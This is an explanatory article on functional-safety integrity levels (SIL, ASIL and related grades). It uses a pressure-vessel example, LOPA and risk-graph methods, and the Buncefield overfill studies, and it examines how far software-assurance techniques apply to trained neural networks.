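# Safety integrity levels for learned components and generative AI

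## What does a safety integrity level grade?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection by electrical, electronic and programmable systems, which must work correctly to keep a machine or plant from hurting anyone. A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, that engineers give to one protective task of such a system. The grade sets how often the task may fail and how strictly the builders must develop the equipment that performs it.

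Safety integrity levels (SILs) come from IEC 61508, a standard in seven parts. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began publishing it in 1998 and issued a second edition in 2010. Other standards adapt it to particular industries, including IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for cars. All of these standards developed around equipment built to a specification written in advance, whereas learned components acquire their behaviour from training data. Whether learned components can carry a SIL, or whether a chatbot could, depends first on what the grade applies to.

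### The vocabulary, on one pressure vessel

Part 4 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) defines *harm* as physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as gas held under pressure in a vessel at a chemical plant. The *hazardous event* in this example is the vessel bursting. Whether it injures anyone depends on who is nearby and whether they can get away. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and *tolerable risk* is the risk that people accept in a given context, based on their society's current values. The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so something can be safe and still carry some risk.

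The vessel, with its pumps and pipework, is the *equipment under control*. An ordinary control system runs it and keeps the pressure at the level the process requires. That control system can fail, so the designers add a pressure trip, which opens a valve to vent the gas if the pressure climbs too far. Once the pressure has dropped, the vessel is in a *safe state*. IEC notes that some equipment stays in a safe state only while something keeps controlling it. An aircraft in flight is an example.

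The trip is a *safety function*. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of a technical report by ISO and IEC on AI in functional safety, repeats the standard's definition of a safety function as one that is meant to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". "Keep the plant safe" does not meet this definition, because it names no event and nobody could say when it had failed. In an introductory overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives an example that does, for a vessel like this: to prevent a rupture, the valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar.

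That sentence covers only what has to happen, which engineers work out by analysing the hazards. The overview then adds how dependably it has to happen, which they work out by assessing the risk. This trip needs SIL 2, with a risk reduction of 150. A *demand* is any occasion when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar and the valve must open. A risk reduction of 150 means that the trip may fail to respond to about one demand in 150.

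### A property of the function

For the vessel to vent, a sensor has to read the pressure, a logic solver (usually a small industrial computer) has to compare the reading with the limit, and the valve has to open. If the valve sticks, the vessel won't vent even if the sensor works perfectly. This is why IEC says that "SIL is a property of a safety function", and why the level covers the whole chain from sensor to valve.

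Everyday usage is looser and often assigns SILs to devices or whole systems. Catalogues offer SIL 3 controllers, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an American expert committee, gives traffic lights at intersections as an example of SIL 1 systems and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of SIL 4. This shorthand is harmless if the reader can tell which function is meant, which for the traffic lights might be never showing green to two crossing roads at once. Without a function, the number has no meaning. The trade publication instrumentation.co.za makes the same point about single devices and uses the more careful phrase "SIL capability" for what their manufacturers may claim, which is that the device is fit to serve in a function of that level if the rest of the chain is fit too. Neither a chip on its own nor the company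 that makes it has a SIL, and the same logic solver can serve a SIL 1 function in one plant and a SIL 3 function in another.

IEC leaves it to the people who analyse the particular risk to decide which level a function needs. The standard offers them a framework and some example techniques, but no list of functions with their proper levels.

### The two tables

The IEC standard gives each level two kinds of *target failure measure*, one for functions that almost never have to act and one for functions that act all the time. Part 1, which covers the general requirements, has a table for each.

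The first is for *low demand*, which means no more than one demand a year, as with the pressure trip. It uses PFDavg, the average probability that the function fails dangerously on demand. A valve that opens for no reason is not a dangerous failure, because it loses the plant a day's production but hurts no one. The probability is averaged over time because a stuck valve can go unnoticed until the next test, so the chance of a hidden fault grows between tests.

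| SIL | PFDavg (low demand) | Equivalent risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

Risk reduction is the reciprocal of PFDavg, so the trip's figure of 150 corresponds to a PFDavg of about 0.0067, which is in the SIL 2 row.

The second table covers *high demand* operation, in which the function is called on more than once a year, and *continuous* operation, in which the function keeps the equipment in its safe state from moment to moment. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reprints IEC's own explanation, gives a furnace's burner control and fly-by-wire as examples of continuous operation. A dangerous failure in continuous operation leads directly to a hazard unless some other protection prevents it, so counting demands makes little sense.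 The table's measure is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | PFH (high demand or continuous) | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour | 11 to 114 years |

Each figure in the second scale is the matching figure in the first divided by 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year (8,760). A function that faces one demand a year and fails one time in a hundred will fail to respond about once a century, or roughly 10⁻⁶ times per hour. The two tables therefore nearly agree at one demand a year, the border between the modes. The draft third edition (IEC, 2025), which went out for a vote in February 2025, has separate entries for low, high and continuous demand.

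The IEC does not allow a target below the bottom of either scale, 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a single safety-related system. Its reason is that relatively complex systems cannot currently achieve lower figures, though a simple device might.

### Failures with a rate and failures without one

Equipment can miss these targets in two ways, and the standard treats them so differently that each SIL combines two separate requirements.

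*Random hardware failures* come from physical degradation, such as corroding contacts and hardening seals. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but a manufacturer with a hundred thousand relays in the field knows roughly what fraction fails each year. Engineers use such rates, along with the effects of spare channels and regular tests, to calculate a PFDavg or a PFH, which they compare with the table.

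A *systematic failure* has a deterministic cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. Suppose a programmer sets a pressure trip to 26 bar instead of the specified 2.6 bar. The trip will then fail to act whenever the pressure is between those two values. Installing a new controller with the same program won't fix the fault, and a second identical channel will fail in the same way at the same time.

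In the 1970s designers worried mainly about random failures. As systems grew more complex, systematic failures became more important, and according to IEC this led to the idea of the SIL. The overview cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents that involved control systems. The investigators traced 44% of them (15 cases) primarily to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation and commissioning, so well over half of the faults were in place before the equipment entered service. Changes after commissioning accounted for another 20%, and operation and maintenance for 15%. The percentages are imprecise because the sample is small, but it would have to be a very unusual sample for the overall pattern to be wrong.

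An engineer cannot sensibly assign a failure rate to a mistyped limit. In the introduction to Part 4, IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still allows engineers to consider the target failure measure achieved if their project has met every requirement of the standard. Those requirements prescribe ways of working that avoid and control mistakes, based on experience and judgement from industrial practice. The pressure trip's figure of 0.0067 is therefore partly a calculation from the wear of relays and valves, and partly a convention about how careful people are when they follow certain methods.

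The standard calls the second part *systematic capability*, the confidence that an element, such as a sensor or a piece of software, is free enough of built-in mistakes for a function of a given level. It also runs from 1 to 4, and the whole function is generally limited to the level of its weakest element. An assessor checks a finished design for this capability, for the minimum hardware redundancy the level requires, and for the calculated failure probability. A good result on one does not make up for a shortfall on another. According to *SILs explained*, a guide from the British engineers' society SOE, the level is set first, and both the hardware and the systematic design measures follow from it.

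All software failures are systematic. A program does not wear out, and given the same inputs and internal state, it behaves the same way every time. It fails when an input reaches a mistake that was there from the start. (The memory chip that holds it can decay, but that is a hardware failure.) The standard therefore assigns code no failure rate and instead prescribes development techniques, with more of them at higher levels. IEC defines software broadly as programs, procedures, rules and data, and notes that it added "data" to an older definition. On a plain reading, this definition includes the numbers inside a trained model.

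### Components that learn, and services that generate

A *learned component* is a system part that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from a programmer. For example, a camera unit might have to stop a robot arm when a person enters its work area. To build it, developers collect thousands of images and label the ones with people in them. They then run an algorithm that adjusts the millions of numerical parameters of a neural network to reduce a *loss function*, a score of the network's mistakes on those images. Programmers write the code that trains and runs the network, but nobody writes down what a person looks like. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes such development as driven less by specification and more by observation of data, and says the known measures against systematic failures therefore need extending.

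A *generative AI service* uses a trained model to answer open-ended requests with text, images, code or actions. The National Academies explain that such models first learn from Internet-scale data by predicting one part of an example from the rest, typically the next word of a sentence from the words before it. A second phase of training then fits them to particular tasks. While the camera unit only has to choose between two answers to one question, a generative service takes almost any request. No one has listed in advance the conditions in which people will use it or the outputs it may produce.

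Suppose the camera unit misses a worker crouching behind a pallet, even though every circuit works, the arithmetic is correct, and the code does what its authors intended. The error is in the fitted parameters, and the National Academies give several reasons why such errors are normal. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even a perfect score on the training images does not guarantee correct results on new ones. A model cannot be trusted on inputs unlike its training data, but "unlike" is hard to define for images because almost every picture is far from every other in raw pixels. Inspecting the parameters does not help much, because people cannot tell from them what the model has failed to learn. More data may not fix the problem either. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that common observations can steer a model away from real but rare situations, such as a worker crouching.

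Engineers call a shortcoming like this a *functional insufficiency*, a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers it for road vehicles. In the older vocabulary it resembles a systematic failure, because the network makes the same miss on the same image until somebody retrains it, but there is no error such as a mistyped limit to find.

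The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, which is excellent for that benchmark of labelled pictures, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. They judge the gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is mistakes per picture and the second, in IEC 61508, is dangerous failures per hour. Many of the mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would endanger nobody. Also, 10⁻⁹ is the strictest end of SIL 4, and most functions have much milder targets. The 5 percent can't be treated as an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) either, although 0.05 would fall inside the SIL 1 band. It is an average over the pictures in a benchmark, while a PFDavg concerns the situations that actually call on the function, which may look nothing like the benchmark.

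## How do severity and demand rate set the level?

The level of a safety function follows from the hazard it guards against. Engineers estimate how often the hazardous event would happen without the function, decide how often they can tolerate it, and make the function reliable enough to reduce the first frequency to the second. Greater severity lowers the tolerable frequency, and more frequent demands increase how often the event would happen without the function, so both tend to raise the level.

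### The gap between two frequencies

When a pressure vessel has no trip fitted, IEC calls the frequency of the hazardous event F_np ("np" for no protection) in Part 5 of its standard, which collects example methods. The estimate includes the ordinary control system and the people who run the plant, because both affect how often the pressure rises out of control. If the control system fails dangerously about once in ten years, and an operator shuts the wrong valve about as often, the pressure rises out of control 0.2 times a year, or once in five years.

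The standards limit how reliable a designer can claim the control system is. In the process industry, a designer cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, roughly one failure in eleven years, for a control system that wasn't built as a safety system. To claim a lower rate, the designer has to develop the control system to the safety standard too.

The tolerable frequency, F_t, is a social choice. The factors IEC lists include the law, regulators' guidance, expert advice and agreement between the parties involved. In the 2025 draft of the third edition, IEC explains that companies usually set a target for the most exposed worker, covering everything that could kill that person at work in a year. A single safety function can therefore use up only part of the target. The target for members of the public is normally stricter. Where one event could kill many people, companies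 often set a separate limit on how frequently accidents of each size may happen, because both they and the public are especially averse to large ones.

Suppose the plant settles on one burst in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. IEC's formula for a single protective function is:

PFDavg ≤ F_t / F_np = 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005

The trip may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which is in the SIL 3 band. Severity has no symbol in the formula because it is already used to set F_t. If a burst could at worst bruise someone, the plant might tolerate 0.01 bursts a year, and the same calculation would give a PFDavg of 0.05, which is SIL 1.

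### Adding up the layers

Most vessels have more than one protection. Suppose this one also has a relief valve, a spring-loaded mechanical valve that opens under pressure, and that it fails one time in ten for reasons unrelated to the trip. Only 0.02 runaways a year then get past the relief valve, so the trip's PFDavg can be as high as 0.0001 / 0.02 = 0.005. That is SIL 2, one level lower than the trip would need without the relief valve.

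*Layer-of-protection analysis*, or LOPA, applies the same reasoning to a whole chain of events. Analysts list the *initiating events* that could start an accident and add up their frequencies. They multiply the total by the probability that each independent protection layer fails, and then by *conditional modifiers*, such as the probability that spilled fuel ignites or that someone is nearby. If the result is above the tolerable frequency, a new safety function has to bring it down to that level.

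Britain has an unusually well-documented set of these studies. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overfilled and the vapour exploded. Fuel storage companies later sent LOPA studies of their own tanks to the Health and Safety Executive, and Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 of them. In one, the initiating events came to 0.95 a year and the modifiers multiplied to 0.04. Three existing layers had failure probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.42, which multiply to about 0.05. The expected frequency of a fatal accident was therefore:

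0.95 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.0019 a year

The company's target was one in a million. On these figures, a new overfill trip would need a PFDavg of about 0.0005, or SIL 3. The study still recommended SIL 2, which Chambers and colleagues thought reasonable because the data were so uncertain and some of the values looked too cautious.

### When demands are frequent

If the vessel had 20 demands a year and no relief valve, the formula above would give 0.0001 / 20 = 0.000005. This is stricter than SIL 4 and below the lowest figure that IEC accepts for a single system, so it would seem that no trip could protect the vessel.

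The formula no longer applies at 20 demands a year, because the function is then in high-demand mode and is measured by PFH. The target is the tolerable frequency converted to an hourly rate, which is 0.0001 / 8,760, or about 1.1 in 100 million per hour. That is SIL 3, and it would still be SIL 3 at 200 demands a year. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the reason, which is that the rate of dangerous failures in this mode equals the rate of hazardous events.

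The demand rate drops out because a broken trip stays broken until somebody finds out. Suppose a trip fails dangerously at a rate λ, nobody notices until the next test, and the tests are a time T apart. If demands arrive at random at a rate d, the fraction of failures that meet a demand before the next test is:

1 − (1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT)

With yearly tests and 0.2 demands a year, about 9% of dangerous failures end in a burst. The tests catch the other 91% first, and doubling the demands nearly doubles the number of bursts. At 20 demands a year, 95% of dangerous failures end in a burst, and at 200 it is 99.5%, so more demands can hardly add any bursts. Analog Devices' *Hazardous event rate* likewise states that hazardous events cannot happen more often than undetected dangerous failures of the function.

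The two modes correspond to small and large values of dT in this expression. When dT is small, the fraction is close to dT/2, so the burst rate is about λ × dT/2. This matches the low-demand formula, which multiplies the demand rate by PFDavg, because a failed trip goes undetected for half a test interval on average and its PFDavg is therefore about λT/2. When dT is large, the fraction approaches 1 and the burst rate approaches λ. The low-demand formula is wrong at 20 demands a year because it counts every missed demand as a separate burst. A trip that stayed dead for six months would miss about ten demands, but the vessel would burst at the first.

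This means that the required reliability rises more slowly than the demand rate. With yearly tests, the trip can be allowed to fail dangerously about once in 1,000 years at 0.2 demands a year, and about once in 10,000 years at 20 demands a year, so a hundred times the demands requires ten times the reliability. If the relief valve fails one time in ten, it would still relax the target at the higher demand rate to about 1.1 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, or SIL 2, provided that someone notices when the valve has opened and repairs the trip before the next demand.

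All of this assumes that a failure persists. The camera unit that misses a crouching worker hasn't broken, and it may detect the next person. Each entry into the robot's work area is another chance of a miss, so the demand rate stays in the calculation. If the unit misses one entry in 10,000 and people enter 20 times a day, it will miss about 0.7 entries a year, and twice as many if they enter twice as often. A conventional program that fails on certain inputs behaves in the same way. For either one, a failure rate per hour means little without the number and kind of demands it is based on.

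### The risk graph

*On the use of LOPA and risk graphs for SIL determination* (2014) ranks a fully quantitative analysis as the most rigorous way to choose a level. Many plants lack the data for one. The *risk graph* is a decision tree that replaces the frequencies with four questions:

- C: how bad are the consequences?
- F: how often, and for how long, are people in the danger zone?
- P: can they avoid the event once it starts?
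- W: how likely is the event without the safety function?

The answers to C, F and P lead to one of six rows, with worse answers leading further down, and W picks the column. The equipment maker ABB prints a version with these results:

| Row | W3 (most likely) | W2 | W1 (least likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | no special requirements | none | none |
| X2 | SIL 1 | no special requirements | none |
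| X3 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | no special requirements |
| X4 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| X5 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| X6 | one function is not enough | SIL 4 | SIL 3 |

Suppose the vessel falls in row X4. Without the relief valve, a burst is in the most likely category, W3, and the trip needs SIL 3. According to IEC, the W scale also accounts for protection from other measures, so counting the relief valve moves the vessel to W2 and lowers the trip's requirement to SIL 2. The graph matches the arithmetic here because each step across a row changes the required SIL by one level, roughly a factor of ten.

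The graph has a tolerable risk built into it, even though none is written on it. Before using the graph, a company has to *calibrate* it, which means defining the categories so that the resulting levels meet the company's own risk target. IEC's draft third edition describes a cautious way to do this, in which the company sets the boundaries so that a case at the worst end of every category still meets the target. Few real cases are that bad in every category, so most functions get a higher level than they need.

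Primatech, a consultancy, warns that calibration can confuse practitioners and lead to wrong results, and that a risk graph cannot show the overall risk of a plant. *An improved risk graph approach for determination of safety integrity levels (SILs)* points out that F mixes two factors and P mixes five, including how skilled the operators are and how fast the event develops. An analyst who finds skilled operators but a very sudden event has to combine both into one answer for P.

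### Grades in other industries

Under IEC 62061, machinery designers use a numerical method similar to the risk graph. According to course material from Aalto University, they score how often people are exposed, how probable the hazardous event is and how easily people can avoid it. They then add the scores and look up the sum against the severity in a table to find the SIL. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* explains the reasoning behind such schemes, and an annex derives the tolerable risk limits they imply.

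The car standard, ISO 26262, uses an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. An analyst rates each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure is how much of a car's life it spends in the relevant driving situation, and controllability is how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. A table in the standard turns the ratings into a level, and adding the three digits gives the same answer. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower is labelled QM (quality management), which Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, describe as needing no safety management.

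If the steering locks at motorway speed, people may die (S3). Cars spend much of their time on such roads (E4) and few drivers could avoid the harm (C3), so the sum is 10 and the level is D. If the steering only turns heavy and most drivers could still hold their lane, controllability improves to C2, the sum drops to 9 and the level is C. C2 requires that at least 90% of drivers could avoid the harm; below that, the rating is C3. Salay and colleagues note that driver assistance can erode drivers' skills and their ability to step in. A fault that an attentive driver would have handled could therefore deserve C3 once drivers rely on the system.

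| Scheme | What sets the grade | Does demand rate enter? | Does software get a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1–4 (IEC 61508) | Gap between the unprotected and the tolerable risk | Yes in low demand; it drops out in high demand | No. The level sets development methods |
| ASIL A–D (ISO 26262, cars) | Severity, exposure, controllability | Only roughly, through exposure | No. Hardware has rate targets at the higher levels |
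| Performance level a–e (ISO 13849, machinery) | Severity, exposure, possibility of avoidance | Only roughly, through exposure | No. The whole function has a PFH band |
| Development assurance level A–E (aviation) | Severity of the failure's effect on the aircraft and the people aboard | No | No. Probability targets apply to failures of aircraft systems |
| Software safety class A–C (IEC 62304, medical devices) | Severity of possible injury, after controls outside the software | No | No. The analyst assumes that the software will fail |

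Aviation and medical software come closest to grading by severity alone. An aircraft function whose failure could destroy the aircraft normally gets level A, even if the crew rarely needs it, although independent backups can lower the level of individual parts. The medical standard leaves out frequency because there is no accepted way to estimate how often software will fail. The analyst instead sets the probability of failure to 1 and assesses how badly the failure could hurt a patient.

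The five schemes differ on demand, but they all treat software the same way IEC 61508 does. For a learned component, the grade therefore specifies practices for building the software, but no error rate for the model on its own.

### How far to trust the result

Every method depends on inputs that people supply, and the Buncefield studies show that these can be unreliable. Many of the studies took failure rates and human error probabilities straight from example tables in the process-industry standard, without showing that they suited the site. Several stated a risk target of one in a million without making clear what the risk was or who faced it. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its conclusion would change if an input were wrong.

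A later round of studies had many of the same problems, although the companies writing them had new guidance. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A discussion of some common pitfalls*, report that some companies assumed an operator would make a mistake only once in 1,000 attempts, which specialists consider very low without strong evidence. One engineer could not say where his company's error probabilities came from, only that it had always used them. Other studies used data on blowouts at offshore platforms to estimate the chance that a cloud of petrol vapour would ignite.

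The total frequency of initiating events, an intermediate result, ranges from 0.000235 to 11.8 a year across the 15 studies, a factor of about 50,000. Part of this spread reflects differences between the sites, and part reflects how analysts counted events. Some seem to have counted every oversized delivery as an initiating event, while others first multiplied by the probability that several people would make mistakes. The spread shows how much freedom the method leaves analysts, but it does not measure how far two of them would disagree about the same tank. Chambers and colleagues warn that breaking an event into supposedly independent steps can make its frequency unrealistically low.

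The recommended levels vary much less. Eleven of the 15 studies arrived at SIL 2, but in the reviewers' table, the risk reduction those eleven still needed ranges from a factor of about 2 to a factor of about 1,900. Only two of them fall in the SIL 2 band, while eight needed less and one needed more. Many companies seem to have chosen SIL 2 because they thought it was a sensible level for an overfill trip, whatever the calculation gave. The reviewers were content with the outcome because most of the companies erred on the strict side.

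Wrongly assuming that layers are independent can cause the largest errors, because LOPA multiplies probabilities and each wrongly counted layer makes the plant look several times safer. In many of the studies, two supposedly separate layers used the same level sensor or controller. Some relied on an operator to respond to an alarm when that operator was already responsible for watching the tank fill. Chambers and Pearson add that if the accident begins with a failed tank gauge, the analyst cannot claim credit for the gauge's own high-level alarm. Analysts also double-counted when applying the modifiers. For example, they might cite a site's small staff once to argue that nobody would be in the danger area and again to argue that nobody would die.

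Even a small shared weakness can invalidate the vessel calculation. Suppose the trip's valve and the relief valve vent through the same pipe, which is blocked on one demand in 1,000. At 0.2 demands a year, the blockage alone causes 0.0002 bursts a year, twice the tolerable frequency. Raising the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 4 would not help, because neither valve can vent gas through a blocked pipe.

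## Which software requirements of a level does a learned model fail to meet?

If analysts assign SIL 2 to the camera unit's task of stopping the robot arm for people, the software developers have to meet the requirements for that level. Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, sets these out in tables of techniques, and Part 6 of ISO 26262 has similar tables for cars. The ordinary code that loads each image and runs the network can meet these requirements. The trained parameters fail most of the requirements that depend on a person writing down what the software should do or reading it to see how it works.

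### From a level to a list of techniques

Each table covers one stage of development, such as architecture or unit testing. Each row gives a technique and its grade at each level: highly recommended (HR), recommended (R) or, in IEC 61508, not recommended (NR). A dash means there is no recommendation for or against the technique. Two of the rows below come from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, as Salay and colleagues reprint it. The other two come from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which Braband and Schäbe (2020) cite in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*.

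| Technique | SIL 1 or ASIL A | SIL 2 or ASIL B | SIL 3 or ASIL C | SIL 4 or ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful degradation (ISO 26262-6) | R | R | HR | HR |
| Independent parallel redundancy (ISO 26262-6) | – | – | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction (IEC 61508-3) | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration (IEC 61508-3) | – | NR | NR | NR |

The columns pair the levels of the two scales only by rank, and ASIL B is not equivalent to SIL 2. Graceful degradation means giving up less important functions to keep the vital ones running. Independent parallel redundancy means running a second, differently written program beside the first, and it is highly recommended only at ASIL D.

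Under IEC 61508, developers may omit a highly recommended technique, or use one that is not recommended, if they can justify the choice to the assessor. A network could therefore miss a single technique and still meet the requirements. But whole groups of techniques don't work for networks, and developers have no recognised substitute to offer.

### Specification and traceability

The tables assume a complete specification. Developers refine a safety requirement into software requirements, then a design, then code, and check each stage against the one before. This is easy for the pressure trip, because the valve has to open at 2.6 bar. The camera unit also has a clear safety requirement, to detect people in the work area, but its software requirements are difficult to write because they should state what a person looks like.

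Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try to specify what a pedestrian is. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is very likely a pedestrian, but this rule misses people in wheelchairs and people whose heads are hidden behind something. An object 8 feet tall or more is very likely not a pedestrian, but most shorter objects aren't pedestrians either. "Leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is.

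Training images do not fill the gap. A specification covers every input to which it applies, while a training set covers only its own examples. Developers can still write a partial specification, such as a rule that moving a person slightly within the picture must not change the answer. If F is the network's answer for an image I, and g shifts the contents of the image one pixel to the right, the rule is:

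F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

This is a real constraint on every possible image, but a network that never detected anyone would also satisfy it.

Detection is easier to specify for industrial sensors than for street scenes. Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469 cites existing standards for sensors that detect people. These standards break detection down into measurable criteria, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a set tolerance, which can apply to a network as to any other technology. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers first ask whether they need a learned model at all. Engineers can fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it with lidar or radar. This requirement is also stricter than detecting pedestrians, since every pedestrian is an obstacle, but in a factory it would make a robot arm stop for pallets as well as people.

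The requirement for a specification therefore still applies to the camera unit, but the developers can meet it only in part. As a result, they also lose some *traceability*, the ability to follow each requirement forward to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to its requirement. An assessor can point to the line of the pressure trip's code that contains the number 2.6, but nobody can point to the network parameters that deal with crouching workers. Developers can link that hazard to a set of images of crouching workers but can trace it no further, because training blends the influence of all the images into the same parameters.

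According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, developers of conventional software usually design the measures against different risks so that they do not interfere with each other, and verify each one separately. With a neural network, however, adding training images to reduce one risk can disturb what the network has learned about another.

Some researchers hope to extend traceability to learned models with interpretability methods, which estimate what in an input influenced the output. One such method suggested that a steering network had learned to respond to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) notes that nobody had proven such explanations complete enough for traceability. It adds that designers used them in practice to improve networks, not to support safety assessments.

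### Modules and source code

Both standards call for small modules with limited complexity and well-defined interfaces, so that people can understand and test each one. The whole network can serve as one such module, which takes in images and returns a yes or no. Inside the network, the usual limits have little meaning. Annex A suggests counting nodes, layers and connections instead of lines of code, and redefining complexity, because deep networks typically have no branching statements. Limiting the number of nodes keeps the network smaller but does not divide it into parts with separate jobs. Salay and colleagues point out that any division of labour inside a network emerges during training, and that retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. An assessor who had worked out what one part did might have to start again after the next update.

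In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues trained a network to produce steering commands directly from raw sensor data, without the usual separate components for finding lanes and planning a path. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such end-to-end designs, because assessors would have no stable components to examine.

Source code review applies only to the code around a learned model. ISO 26262 lists ten design principles for software units, including no recursion, limited use of pointers and no use of one variable name for several purposes. Developers can follow all ten in the program that runs the network and in the libraries it uses, but the principles don't apply to the network's parameters, which contain no pointers or variable names. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the principles are meant to prevent faults and make software readable. In 2018 they found that machine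 learning had no generally accepted rules that served these purposes.

Reviewers also conduct walk-throughs, in which they go through the code together step by step. They cannot do this with a learned model, because it consists of millions of numbers. If a person detector were readable, they could spot faulty logic even without a specification, because they know what a person looks like.

### Coverage and static analysis

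*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Full statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once, and full branch coverage means that every decision has come out both true and false. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) is stricter, because the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Mohseni and colleagues note that the required measure depends on the integrity level. In conventional code, testers can use an untested branch to identify a case they forgot, such as a dead sensor.

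A handful of test images, or even one, can achieve full code coverage of a network. In a common type of network, the program multiplies numbers by parameters, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. It repeats this for every unit in every layer, so every image runs the same statements. The only decision is whether a sum is negative, and a single image tests both outcomes because it produces thousands of sums, some negative and some positive. MC/DC requires no further tests because the decision has only one condition. The developers could therefore report 100% statement, branch and MC/DC coverage without having tested the network on a crouching worker.

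The underlying reason, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards, is that the structure of conventional code corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, while most data-driven AI lacks this correspondence. Researchers have proposed substitute coverage measures, including an adapted MC/DC and *neuron coverage*, which measures how many of the network's units the tests have activated. These are harder to satisfy with one image, but programmers don't create individual units to handle particular situations, so testers can't tell from an inactive unit which situation they missed.

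*Static analysis* examines software without running it, and some forms suit networks well. Engineers can calculate the longest time the program could take, which should be easier than usual when every image requires the same operations. They can also map the possible paths through the program, which is called control-flow analysis, but this reveals little because there is hardly more than one path.

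A more useful approach for the parameters is to have a program either prove that a stated property holds for every input in some range or find a counterexample. Katz and colleagues published such a tool for neural networks in 2017. Mohseni and colleagues caution that the general problem is NP-hard, which means the computation required can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. The tool also needs a precise property to prove. It could in principle check the rule about shifted images, but it cannot check that the network detects every person without a precise definition of a person.

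### Counting the techniques that survive

Salay and colleagues tried to measure how much of ISO 26262 remained usable for learned components. Their two studies concern the 2011 edition, which ISO has since replaced, so the counts are out of date.

The 2017 study found 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual software units. The researchers assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units and would program the architecture that connects them. They sorted the 34 techniques into those that work unchanged, those that need adapting and those that do not apply, which made up about 40%. Most of those that work unchanged, such as testing with values at the edge of the permitted range, treat the software as a black box. Fault injection also still applies, because testers can break connections in a network or randomly change its parameters. The highly recommended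 techniques that still apply are mostly for the lower ASILs.

A count like this gives a rule about variable names the same weight as a major test method. The 2018 study, which went through every requirement in Part 6 and counted 83 methods, partly corrected for this. Salay and Czarnecki gave a recommended method 1 point and a highly recommended one 2, then calculated the share of points that remained when developers lacked either a specification or an interpretable implementation. They averaged the results over the four ASILs:

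| What the developers have | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretable implementation, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, no interpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A typical deep network lacks both. The study has no score for that case, but any method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is. The share of methods that still work is therefore at most 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

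The testing figures also cover only whether developers can carry out a test, not whether a network passes it. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every failure on the test set as serious, at every ASIL. Programmers can correct known software errors, unlike random hardware failures. Trained networks normally get some test images wrong, and retraining to fix those errors may introduce others.

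To fill the gaps, the study proposed a dozen new requirements. For example, developers would have to check their data against a written specification, justify choosing a less interpretable model than the task needs, and investigate why tests pass as well as why they fail. The 2017 study had suggested a more general remedy of stating the purpose of each technique, such as making software clearer, and letting developers choose a method that achieves it.

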